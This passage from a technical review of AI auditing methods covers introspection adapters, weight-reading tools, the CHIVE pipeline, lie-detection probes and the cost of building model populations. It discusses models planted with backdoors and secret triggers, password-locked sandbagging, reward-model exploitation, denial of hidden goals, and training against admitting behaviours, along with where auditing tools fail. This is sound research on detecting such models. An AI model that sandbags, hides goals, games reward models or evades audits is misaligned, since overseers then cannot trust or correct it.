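The order of addition does not matter, so one can also think of W₀ + T as a separate interpreter that takes Δ as input.

Goel and colleagues' first population has 4,760 models. Each one refers to a particular topic, such as the NBA, in its answers when the prompt opens with a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models and tested it on the other 100, whose topics were new. A judge scored each guess at the topic from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the average was 1.21 when they asked the models directly, 1.38 when another language model guessed from the answers to 20 questions, and 4.76 with the adapter. The adapter still averaged 4.58 on models triggered by an invisible character instead of a code, so it had not just learned to recognise the code's format.

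The second population has 8,860 models. Each learned 100 invented news stories that expand on one headline, and the adapter's task is to recover the headline. Goel and colleagues then tried each adapter on the other population:

| Adapter (Qwen3-4B) | Score on hidden topics | Score on headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

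The adapter learned almost nothing about one kind of model from training on thousands of the other kind. The 4,660 topics all involve the same kind of behaviour, so they count as only one data point about new kinds.

The adapters also failed to find triggers. Goel and colleagues trained new ones to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, but these identified none of the 100 test codes on any of five base models. The researchers suggest, partly as speculation, that finding a trigger may be much harder than seeing what it does, just as recovering a password from its scrambled form is much harder than seeing what the password unlocks.

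### The introspection-adapter population

Shenoy and colleagues kept this method but made the population far more varied. They fine-tuned 682 models, mostly from Llama 3.3 70B in their main experiments, in eight categories:

| Category | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when fixing spelling |
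| Heuristics | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roleplay | 100 | Downplays fire risks |
| Benign roleplay | 100 | Acts as a safety-focused medical expert |
| Obscured malign | 56 | Builds unhealthy dependence, hidden among harmless quirks |
| Sandbagging | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only with a password |

For most categories, they instructed the base model to show a behaviour, kept the responses that did, and fine-tuned a copy on them. They paired each model with questions such as "Are there unique behaviors you display only on specific prompts?" and a first-person description of its behaviour. The adapter T then minimises

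L(T) = −average of log p(y | x; W₀ + Δᵢ + T)

where x is a question and y is the correct description for model i. Only T changes during training, so the same adapter has to work for every Δᵢ.

A second stage uses DPO to discourage invented answers. Shenoy and colleagues withhold 10 percent of the models from the first stage and collect the adapter's answers about them, so the answers include its mistakes on unfamiliar models. A judge scores these answers from 1 to 10. The pool also includes the true description, scored 10, and descriptions of unrelated behaviours, scored 1. In each training pair, the preferred answer scores at least 7 and at least 2 points more than the rejected one. This stage raised the rate of correct descriptions, and raised it more on *AuditBench* than on most of the training categories.

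They also tried to remove incidental cues. For example, the training responses for a model that always picks the cheapest home might state that rule, so another model rewrote them to leave it out. Each backdoor dataset also includes about 1,000 counterexamples, half with triggers borrowed from other backdoor datasets and half with triggers that no dataset uses, all followed by ordinary responses. The adapter therefore can't infer the behaviour from the presence of a trigger alone. But these controls work within each model's data, so they can't remove the similarity that comes from training all 682 models to imitate example responses.

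### The comparison on AuditBench

The most successful adapter was trained on 598 models from six of the eight categories, excluding sandbagging and obscured malign. With this adapter, the *AuditBench* investigator succeeded in 59 percent of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53 percent for the best rival tool and 44 percent for the best white-box tool.

In the current *AuditBench* results, the best rival, plain-text continuation, scores 58.0 percent. The 53 percent may date from before Sheshadri and colleagues fixed a bug in their KTO data and repeated every experiment. Or Shenoy and colleagues may have left out plain-text continuation, which would explain the figure because the next-best tool now scores 53.2 percent. Either way, the adapter's lead over the best rival could be one point or nothing, and 56 related models are too few to detect such a small difference. Someone would have to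 run the adapter on the corrected models to settle this.

### Models unlike the training set

Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. For each model, another language model condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses. At least one guess was right in 57.8 percent of runs, although the adapter's answers never mentioned the cipher. In one successful run, the top guess was that the model downplays medical emergencies, a common false report. Testing a clean model the same way would have shown how often "complies with harmful requests" appears among the five guesses when the model wasn't trained to do so.

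They also tested a model with 52 separate habits, all of which exploit flaws in the reward model that scores its answers. The model reported 16 of the habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but never mentioned their purpose. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the adapter had learned to report one behaviour per model.

Shenoy and colleagues tested an adapter whose training included the sandbagging category on the two deliberately underperforming models from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. For these models, 33.0 percent of the adapter's answers described some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8 percent for *AuditBench* models that don't underperform. Most of that 33.0 percent described password-locked behaviour like that in the training set, which neither model has. The researchers acknowledge that the two models may share some unrelated feature with their own sandbagging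 models, and they had no benign Llama models to use as a control.

In a fourth test, the behaviour was already in the base model before they trained the adapter, so it was no longer part of Δ. The rate of correct descriptions fell from 22 to 8 percent for one behaviour and from 26 to 10 percent for the other, but it was zero without the adapter. The adapter must therefore do more than read the latest change in weights.

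### More models or more kinds of model?

Shenoy and colleagues measured the effect of variety by training adapters for Qwen3-14B on one, three, five or seven categories. They counted how often individual answers were correct, which is much stricter than allowing an agent ten guesses, so these results can't be compared with the 59 percent. On held-out behaviours from the training categories, accuracy rose from 20.5 percent with one category to 64.4 percent with seven. On *AuditBench*, it rose from 1.9 percent to 10.0 percent with five categories, then levelled off.

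The rise to 64.4 percent is probably less impressive than it looks. Goel and colleagues got nearly perfect scores with a single kind of behaviour, so an accuracy of 20.5 percent suggests that the test included categories the adapter had not been trained on. If so, each category added to the training data also brought it closer to the test. The plateau is uncertain too, because the result for seven categories comes from one adapter, while each of the other results is an average over seven adapters.

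More categories also meant more models. Another experiment helps separate the two effects by keeping all eight categories but using only 40 percent of the behaviours in each. This did not reduce performance on *AuditBench* and reduced it only slightly on held-out behaviours. So beyond about 270 models, adding more of the same kinds helped little with unfamiliar behaviours. Accuracy on held-out behaviours rose with the size of the base model, from 37.7 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3 percent at 14 billion.

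Memorisation may explain part of the plateau. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) trained new adapters on 520 of the Qwen models that Shenoy and colleagues released. By step 300, each model had come up about 18 times and the training loss had fallen below 0.01. Performance on *AuditBench* peaked around then and declined slightly afterwards, because the adapters were learning which description went with which model.

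They address this by merging pairs of training models, as Wang and colleagues merged a model with its parent, and training the adapter to describe both behaviours together. When 75 percent of the training models were merged ones, peak accuracy on *AuditBench* rose by 4.7 percentage points, from about 15 to about 20 percent, averaged over six adapters. Varying the strength of single behaviours, by multiplying each model's change in weights by a random number between 0.7 and 1.3, prevented the late decline but did not raise the peak. However, merging can only recombine behaviours that are already in the population. On models that learned from documents and then had KTO training against admitting their behaviours, merging added only 0.4 points.

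The *LoRAcles* project instead focuses on scale, using up to 100,000 models as training data. It fine-tunes each one on a few ordinary web documents and uses questions about those documents as labels, so nobody has to invent behaviours. It then trains a language model that takes the adapter weights as input. In one sweep, *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*, increasing the number of models from 2,500 to 25,000 roughly doubled average accuracy on *AuditBench*, from 4.8 to 9.8 percent. The number of training steps also rose fivefold, so longer training may account for some of the gain.

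Training on the 25,000 models that had each been trained on random documents worked about as well as training on the roughly 500 models in five categories that Shenoy and colleagues used. Both results are for Qwen3-14B, though the questions and judges differ. If the comparison is fair, one model with a planted behaviour is as useful as dozens of models trained on random documents, at least for finding planted behaviours.

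Further training can matter more than either. ceselder (2026), in *blessed_run_2*, reports 56.0 percent average accuracy on *AuditBench* for a LoRAcle that was also trained with reinforcement learning. For 78.6 percent of the models, at least one of six answers was right. This second figure can't be compared with the introspection adapter's 59 percent, which comes from a different base model and an investigator with ten guesses. The builder also chose this checkpoint partly for its *AuditBench* score, which inflates the result somewhat. Using loose paraphrases of the correct descriptions as the answer key inflates scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5, according to *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b*.

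One should check that the answers of any such tool depend on the model it is reading. *LoRAcle*, a version for a larger Qwen model, tested this by replacing the weights with random noise or another model's weights. Errors were lowest with the right weights and highest with another model's, as expected if the tool reads weights.

### False reports and clean controls

Introspection adapters often report behaviours that a model doesn't have. Shenoy and colleagues saw this especially when they applied an adapter to the base model. Most of the false reports described behaviours from the training set.

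This is what one would expect from the population. All 682 models have a behaviour to report, including the benign ones, so "nothing unusual" is never the right answer. Suppose an adapter recognises the behaviour in 60 percent of planted models and can't tell the other 40 percent from clean ones. For these ambiguous models, the loss is lowest when the adapter gives each answer as often as it is correct in training. If a share c of the population is clean, the adapter should answer "nothing" for ambiguous models with probability

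c / (c + 0.4(1 − c))

With no clean models this is zero, so every clean model gets a false report. With 20 percent clean models it is 38 percent, and with 50 percent it is 71 percent. In this simple case the extra caution has no downside, because the reports it replaces were guesses.

It would probably also suppress some correct but uncertain reports. Shenoy and colleagues trained eight adapters, each with a different one of the eight categories left out. On the *AuditBench* models with misaligned traits, the adapter trained without benign roleplay correctly described the trait in 40.5 percent of answers, compared with 25.6 percent for adapters trained with it. They suspect that training on a hundred models with harmless behaviours made adapters less likely to report harmful ones. But the 40.5 percent comes from a single training run, and they say that results vary a good deal between runs.

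The clean training models would need data as varied as the planted models' data, or the adapter could learn to answer "nothing" whenever it detected the clean dataset. The builder would also need to try several proportions of clean models in the training set, and measure false positives on clean models and missed detections on planted models, using models from new sources.

In another, somewhat encouraging experiment, Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter on yes-or-no questions as well, including whether a model has a particular behaviour, and it answered those with over 90 percent accuracy. So an adapter can learn to reject a specific false suggestion, but nobody has yet shown that it can learn to answer that there is nothing to report.

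### An adapter for each model

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, avoid the need for a population. Their method, the Stabilized Adapter for self-Report (SAR), trains a new adapter for each model under audit. They run the model on up to 500 of its own fine-tuning prompts and on equally many ordinary prompts, then subtract the average activations to get a behaviour direction v. The adapter learns to answer general questions about the model while this loss keeps its activations h close to v:

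L = L_text + L_align + 10 L_stable

L_text keeps the answers fluent. L_align is the average over layers of max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v)), so it penalises activations h whose cosine similarity with the behaviour direction v is below 0.2. L_stable keeps the activations near a direction associated with coherent English, because a model that has learned to switch to French might otherwise answer in French instead of describing that behaviour.

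The comparison of SAR with the introspection adapter used seven Qwen3-14B models with hidden behaviours and one clean control. Each model was asked 100 questions five times, and a question counted as a hit if any of the five answers was right. SAR averaged 66 percent and the introspection adapter 39 percent. The introspection adapter scored 100 percent on two behaviours and below 10 percent on three.

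Both behaviours with perfect scores come from Shenoy and colleagues' population, and according to Kutsyk and Zieliński's reconstruction of the data split, both were in the introspection adapter's training set. The adapter scored close to zero on a third behaviour from the same population, which was apparently held out. Without the two perfect scores, it averages about 16 percent on the planted behaviours.

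SAR also gave fewer false reports, 29 percent of all answers compared with 59 percent. With labels from independent raters, false reports fell only by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7, so Kutsyk and Zieliński's claim that SAR "roughly halves" them is generous.

SAR's main limitation is that it needs the fine-tuning data or very similar data. Someone who downloads a model of unknown origin usually has neither, and an auditor who has the data could just read it. Kutsyk and Zieliński reply that reading the data would not reveal how a model generalises. One of their models learned to answer trivia questions wrongly and then gave false answers to other questions. Their judge found that 420 of SAR's 500 answers described this broader behaviour, but across the three models of this kind, human and other raters agreed with only about 30 percent of such verdicts. A fairer test would give the same data to an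 ordinary language model and ask it to predict what the fine-tuned model will do.

An experiment with five checkpoints of a model that was learning to switch to French gives better evidence that SAR doesn't merely repeat the data. SAR adapters trained on these checkpoints had a hit rate of at most 8 percent while the model had barely learned the behaviour, and above 50 percent once it had. The dataset was the same throughout, though all five checkpoints come from one run.

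### Varying the recipe as well as the behaviour

Kutsyk and Zieliński also retrained a model that inserts French phrases, using a LoRA recipe with a higher rank, a larger scaling constant and no updates to the last ten layers. The introspection adapter's hit rate fell from 100 to 10 percent, while SAR's stayed between 61 and 81 percent. Updating the last ten layers as well did not help, so the cause of the drop must be the rank or the scaling constant. But on a model that learned to name former German cities, the introspection adapter scored 33 percent with the new recipe and zero with the old one.

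Other evidence points towards input scaling. Boëlle and colleagues trained adapters to name the task that a small Gemma model had learned. Even without merging, adapters trained only on rank-1 models scored 3.95 out of 5 on new rank-1 models and 3.89 on rank-64 ones. An early version of *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b* got nothing right on *AuditBench* because the size of its inputs varied 32-fold between ranks. After its builders rescaled the inputs, a new version reached 48.2 percent.

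Each model in the *LoRAcles* training set has a random learning rate and number of epochs. No one seems to have similarly varied rank, scaling and training objective for each planted behaviour. Since about 270 models were enough to reach the plateau on *AuditBench*, a builder could feasibly train each of those behaviours with two or three recipes, then test on a recipe left out of the adapter's training.

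## Models and behaviours that nobody planted

Nobody designed the largest population of models, which is on Hugging Face, a website where people share trained models. In 2025 the site hosted more than 1.5 million models and gained over 100,000 a month. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) proposes mapping them as one graph, the Model Atlas. Each node is a model, with an arrow to every model made from it by fine-tuning, merging or quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory).

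People mostly trained these models to use them, not to test interpretability tools. Researchers could therefore use the collection to test whether tools that work on planted properties also work on ordinary ones, but its records are sparse. Over 60 percent of the models have no documentation, fewer than 30 percent have a listed parent model, and fewer than 15 percent have a reported accuracy.

### Reconstructing the families

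Horwitz and colleagues infer the missing arrows from weights and upload times. They compute the distance between every pair of models, using only 100 neurons from each, and group models that lie close together into families. They then go through each family in order of upload and choose a parent for each model from its nearest neighbours, using four rules:

- A model at zero distance from an earlier one is a re-uploaded copy and gets no children.
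- A quantised model gets no children either, since 99.4 percent of the documented ones have none.
- A parent must be older than its child, as in 99.7 percent of documented pairs.
- If the neighbours closest in weights are also closest in upload time, they are probably successive checkpoints, and the nearest one is the parent. Otherwise they are probably siblings from a search over training settings, and the oldest one is the parent.

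This method found the right parent for 79, 80 and 85 percent of the models in three families. An earlier method, which relies on kurtosis like the one Falk and colleagues tested, was right for 33, 19 and 51 percent. These figures come from models whose uploaders named a parent, and the newer method may do worse on the undocumented majority.

Even a partly reconstructed atlas helps fill in missing labels. The Mistral-7B family has about 17,500 models, but only 300 had a recorded score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. Averaging the scores of a model's five closest labelled relatives gave estimates that had a correlation of 0.885 with the real scores. For interpretability research, the atlas is probably most useful for showing which models to hold out together.

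### Why a million models are not a million data points

If a model's relatives predict its score this well, the model itself adds little new evidence. In the ProbeX study by Horwitz and colleagues, 20 families covered half of about 250,000 models, and 196 covered over 70 percent. Suppose a researcher runs a tool on all 250,000 and averages the results. If family i makes up a share pᵢ of the collection and r is the correlation between members of a family, then

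Var(mean) ≥ rs² Σ pᵢ²

The sum is smallest when the 20 big families are equal in size, in which case they contribute 20 × 0.025² = 0.0125. The whole collection is therefore equivalent to at most 1/(0.0125r) = 80/r unrelated models, or 160 when r = 0.5. A sample with equal numbers from each family would be equivalent to more unrelated models, even with far fewer models in total.

Copies create a different problem, because a random split of the collection can put a model in the training data and its quantised copy in the test data. Some parent models are also missing: of 33,870 models that others name as their parent, 1,612 are no longer on the site.

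Training methods also vary with the kind of model and its release date. People nearly always adapt image classifiers by full fine-tuning, but they mostly use adapters for recent image generators. Adapters account for about half of the models based on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the great majority of those based on newer generators. Merging is about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models. A comparison of adapters with full fine-tuning in this collection is therefore also a comparison of different kinds of model and release years. Statistical adjustment can help only where both methods occur on similar models.

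Even a complete atlas would not record what each model does unexpectedly, or why. Researchers have to find that out by experiment.

### How CHIVE finds and tests natural behaviours

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated such experiments in a pipeline called CHIVE. One of its cases concerns a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. Asked to explain the code, the model Gemma-3-27B claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it really returns 2 to 11. The pipeline works in four steps:

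1. **Sample.** The target model answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. About 91 percent of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30 percent of the time. For each, it writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single answer, and this question then stays fixed.
3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new answers each time and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
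4. **Verify.** A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and only well-supported cases remain.

Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters to a and b, it made the mistake in 1 of 30. With the names "upper" and "lower", the error rate was about 57 percent. Showing the function without the surrounding code made little difference, so the names evidently caused the mistake.

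Karvonen and colleagues base their labels only on the measured effects of edits, because many of the written explanations are probably incomplete. Each test item is a claim that a certain edit changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they drop everything in between. With 30 answers per condition, the difference between two rates near 50 percent has a standard error of about 13 points, so a narrower gap between the cutoffs would have produced many wrong labels. They also removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and effects that did not recur, which left 1,294 claims for Gemma.

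### No gain from reading activations

Karvonen and colleagues scored each tool by giving a predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, the conversation and a claim, and asking for the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also call a tool up to five times. The tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in a short text. The table shows AUROC, the chance that a random true claim gets a higher probability than a random false one.

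| Predictor's information | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, for different numbers of tool calls, and for the unfiltered set of 4,433 claims. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 try overnight to improve each tool's prompts and settings, without success.

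The tools did change the predictors' answers. In one case, Gemma called a tool with the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned and which Gemma had copied from a default setting in the prompt. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. More generally, the autoencoder made Opus more likely to predict no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 percent on false ones.

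The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker hints appeared for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. Adding these hints to the predictor's estimate raised AUROC by 0.001, so nearly everything useful in them was already in the conversation.

Even if such tools are meant to suggest explanations rather than choose between them, their successes need to be compared with the guesses of someone who has only read the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues looked at a small sample of four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour, and the models named the same cause within three guesses at least 60 percent of the time.

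### Training on the same experiments

Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to judge such claims about themselves, using about 37,000 and 40,000 examples respectively. Both models improved greatly on new investigations, including some from simulated safety audits, which were not a source of training data. They came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation.

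The training also carried over to a different task, in which the prompt contains a hint, such as the user's own opinion, and the model must predict whether removing the hint would change the answer. In the test with user opinions, Qwen3-8B predicted a change every time before training. Afterwards it predicted a change for 82 percent of the answers that depended on the opinion and 9 percent of those that did not. The larger model became better at ranking the cases but still predicted a change for only 11 percent of the answers that depended on the opinion.

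A Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. The models' success at predicting their own behaviour is therefore not evidence that they learned to examine themselves. The training seems to teach which features of a prompt tend to matter, which another model can learn equally well.

### What CHIVE says about planted benchmarks

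Karvonen and colleagues contrast their result with tests on planted behaviours, where they say similar tools clearly helped. They suggest that narrow fine-tuning puts content into the activations that nothing in the prompt explains. If a model hides a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active but appears nowhere in the conversation. In CHIVE, the cause is in the prompt among many other things, and it is hard to tell which of them matters.

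This explanation fits the traces that Minder and colleagues found, but CHIVE can't test it, because it includes no planted models.

| Possible reason for the contrast | Does CHIVE isolate it? |
|---|---|
| Behaviours: ordinary mistakes instead of planted quirks | No, all are natural |
| Models: ordinary instead of narrowly fine-tuned | No, all are ordinary |
| Scoring: predicting an edit's effect instead of naming a hidden behaviour | No, it uses one kind of scoring |
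| Tools and the agents using them | Partly, since it varies both but only includes tools that read activations |

Other studies suggest that the scoring matters a lot. In Pando, Zhong and colleagues planted the rules but scored tools by predictions of new decisions, much as CHIVE does. Their sparse autoencoder did not help either. Only the gradient-based tools helped, and they estimate how much each fact affects the answer, which the tool outputs in CHIVE do not. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching because they considered changing the activations close to running the experiment itself.

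The contrast is also less sharp than they imply. In *AuditBench*, one of their examples, white-box tools clearly helped with only one of the four recipes, and Szablewski and colleagues' results depended on the recipe too. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore reasonable evidence that a tool can find the effects of narrow fine-tuning, but poor evidence that it can explain why an ordinary model gave a particular answer.

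CHIVE covers thousands of claims but very few target models, so it is better evidence about behaviours in general than about models in general. Its behaviours are also mostly simple mistakes and odd choices. In a summary published with the paper, Karvonen and colleagues note that safety evaluators more often use these tools to find out what a model believed, for example whether it knew it was concealing something. They conclude that the tools may still be valuable for this purpose, but that causal claims based on them are only suggestive.

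Researchers could separate the effect of planting from the effect of scoring by applying CHIVE's method to planted models. For example, some *AuditBench* models give only positive feedback to Anthropic employees, so researchers could test the claim that changing the user's employer changes the feedback. If activation-reading tools helped with such claims, the scoring alone could not explain CHIVE's result.

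### Lies, planted and natural

No published study seems to have run the same tools on planted and natural cases of one behaviour with the base model, topic and scoring held constant, though work on lying comes closest.

Language models from Chinese developers often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, although they sometimes answer the same questions correctly. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses 90 such questions to test auditing methods. The testbed is natural in that nobody built it for research, but the developers did train the censorship deliberately.

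Only some of the methods that worked on planted models also worked here. Having the model continue plain text, the best tool in *AuditBench*, worked well again. Having it write the user's messages, which had succeeded in over half of the *AuditBench* runs, made answers less honest than using no method. Sparse autoencoders did not clearly help, although they had revealed secrets in planted models such as those in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025).

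Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) come closest to the missing comparison in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, roughly half of which contained a statement that contradicted something well known or established earlier in the conversation. They tested probes of these kinds on censored answers from six models and on eight planted models that deny having a hidden goal. On the censored answers, AUROC was at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. On the planted models, it was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last.

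The natural lies were thus no harder to detect, but the two tests differ in more than whether the lies were planted. The censorship test used only answers that a judge had rated almost entirely false or almost entirely true. True and false answers about Tiananmen also differ in wording, so a probe might respond to official phrasing, whereas true and false denials in the hidden-goal test can be nearly identical. The lowest score on planted lies came from a model trained to underperform at maths. This may not be a failure of the probe, because Hollinsworth and colleagues present evidence that the model did not believe it had this goal when asked. After they added an example of the behaviour to the conversation, AUROC rose to 0.93.

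The conclusion can also depend on the tool. Seven of the eight planted models come from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), which had found probes ineffective at detecting hidden goals.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) used a single model, Llama-3.1-70B, to compare lies told on instruction with spontaneous lies, told when a scenario merely gave the model a reason to lie. Probes trained on spontaneous lies were right 98 percent of the time on instructed ones. Probes trained on instructed lies were right at most 89 percent of the time on spontaneous ones, compared with 93 percent for probes trained on spontaneous lies. The gap was much wider when the probe had to tell invented facts from omitted ones. Probes trained on instructed lies recognised only 16 percent of spontaneous inventions, while those trained on spontaneous lies recognised 93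 percent. A tool developed on artificial cases can therefore detect a problem but misidentify it. However, the artificial lies came from prompts, so these results can't show what happens when a builder trains a model to lie.

The censored models could be used for the missing comparison between natural and planted behaviours. Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned one of them on general honesty data, which raised the share of true facts it revealed over ten answers from 26 to 73 percent. A builder could start from such a model, retrain it with several recipes to give the original false answers, and match how often each version gives them. The natural and replanted models would then share a base model, a topic and a set of questions. Traces of the original censorship might survive the honesty training, so the builder would need to test the honest model for them before replanting anything.

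## What it costs to make enough models

Replanting a censored model's false answers with several recipes and seeds would take dozens of trained models. Training is often not the largest part of the bill. The cost of a population is roughly

C = F·c_data + (n/y)(c_train + c_check) + n·c_store + n·T·k·c_run

F is the number of behaviours, n is the number of models the builder keeps, and y is the yield, the share of trained models good enough to keep. T is the number of tools, and k is the number of times each tool runs on each model. Each c is the cost of one step: writing the data for one behaviour, training one model, checking that the model has its property, storing it, or running one tool on it once.

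| Design | Cost that grows fastest | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Many seeds from scratch | Training | Each seed repeats the whole run |
| A grid of settings | Training | Each new setting multiplies the number of runs |
| Checkpoints throughout training | Storage | Each run produces many full copies |
| Many behaviours planted with adapters | Data | Each behaviour needs its own dataset |
| One behaviour at matched strength | Failed attempts and checks | Most first attempts miss the target rate |
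| A test suite for tools | Tool runs | Models, tools and repeats multiply |

### Counting operations

For each token, a model uses each of its N weights in about one multiplication and one addition, or about 2N operations. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how the error depends on each layer's inputs, which takes another 2N operations, and on each layer's weights, which takes 2N more. Training a model with N weights on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations.

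If the model's weights are frozen and only a small adapter is trained, the software can skip the last of these calculations, which leaves about 4ND. It still has to do the calculation for the inputs, because the error signal must pass through the frozen layers to reach the adapter. Both formulas leave out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which matter more for long texts.

Training one PolyPythias model with 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens takes 6 × (4.1 × 10⁸) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 7.4 × 10²⁰ operations. For the transcript-trained models in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained an adapter on a 70-billion-parameter model with one pass over 6,000 transcripts. If we assume 1,000 tokens per transcript, the adapter trains on 6 million tokens, which takes 4 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (6 × 10⁶), or about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. Training the PolyPythias model therefore takes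 about 440 times as many operations as training the adapter, although the adapter's base model is about 170 times larger.

The ratio depends on the token count. The document-trained models used 40,000 documents, and if we assume 500 tokens per document, the ratio falls to about 130. The ratio also excludes the large model's pretraining, which its developer has already done.

To convert operations into money, we assume that an H100, a widely rented Nvidia chip, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 percent of its peak. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of completed rentals put the price at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53.

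| | 410M model from scratch | Adapter on a 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 7.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| H100 hours | 512 | 1.2 |
| Cost at $2.74 an hour | $1,400 | $3.20 |
| Cost at $3.53 an hour | $1,810 | $4.10 |

These prices change quickly. On one trading platform, the H100 rental price rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). The adapter's real cost would also be somewhat higher, because a model of this size does not fit on one H100 at the usual precision, and loading it onto several chips takes time.

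### What existing populations cost

Schürholt and colleagues trained 50,360 image classifiers in around 30,000 CPU-hours, or about 36 minutes each. At an assumed five cents per CPU-hour, the collection cost about $1,500, roughly the price of training one 410-million-parameter language model.

The 45 new PolyPythias runs took about 1.1 × 10²² operations by the 6ND formula. That is equivalent to about 7,700 H100-hours, or $21,000 to $27,000. The real figure is probably higher because very small models use such chips inefficiently. The nine largest runs account for 60 percent of the total. Van der Wal and colleagues had limited computing power, so they stopped at 410 million parameters and used what they had for seeds and checkpoints. Nine seeds of the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, would have cost about $370,000.

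Their 154 checkpoints per run take up about 1.9 terabytes in total at 16 bits per weight. Resuming training from a checkpoint also requires the optimiser's internal state, which typically triples the size. Schürholt and colleagues saved that state only for the last epoch of each network.

Adapters also reduce storage, though they can still be large. A rank-64 adapter on every weight matrix in Llama 3.3 70B's layers has about 830 million weights, twice as many as the largest PolyPythias model. It takes 1.7 gigabytes of storage, compared with 140 for a full copy of the adapted model.

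*AuditBench* has a very different cost profile. The estimates below assume 1,000 tokens per transcript or test response, 500 tokens per document, $5 per million output tokens from a commercial model, and $2.74 per GPU-hour. They also assume that each adapter trained to stop a model admitting its behaviour used 6 million tokens, and that the two versions of each planted model share one behaviour adapter.

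| Item | Amount | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing data | 84,000 transcripts and 560,000 documents | $1,820 |
| Training | 84 adapters, 136 GPU-hours | $370 |
| Checking behaviour and admissions | 5,600 responses | $30 |
| Running tools | 11,648 investigations | $2,120 |

The investigations consist of 16 runs for each combination of 13 tool configurations and 56 models, and each run generates 25,000 tokens. The estimate includes $670 to keep the audited models running, assuming that each investigation takes ten minutes and that 16 run at once on two GPUs. Running them one at a time would raise this cost to more than $10,000.

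The true total is probably several times higher, because the table leaves out staff time, failed attempts, the plans and judgments that other models write, and everything the investigator reads. Including these would mostly raise the data and tool costs, making training an even smaller share of the total. All 84 adapters together took about a quarter of the compute of one 410-million-parameter run. The bug in the KTO data was expensive to fix because it meant repeating every investigation.

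The 682 models behind the introspection adapters also took little compute to train. The dataset sizes that Shenoy and colleagues report range from 450 to 10,000 examples. At 500 tokens per example, training all 682 models would take about 60 GPU-hours if each were trained on 450 examples for two epochs, and about 660 if each were trained on 10,000 examples for one epoch. Even 660 GPU-hours is not much more than a single 410-million-parameter run takes.

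Shenoy and colleagues nevertheless call the upfront cost high, and much of it comes from the data. Their 100 rare-quirk models needed a million examples in total. For each behaviour, they generated responses with and without it, then used two other models to remove responses that failed to show the behaviour or mentioned it openly. They could have used fewer questions in the later stage, in which the adapter learns from questions and answers about each model. Cutting the questions from 100 to 12 per model lowered the adapter's rate of correct descriptions by only about 6 percent.

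### Tools that cost more than the models

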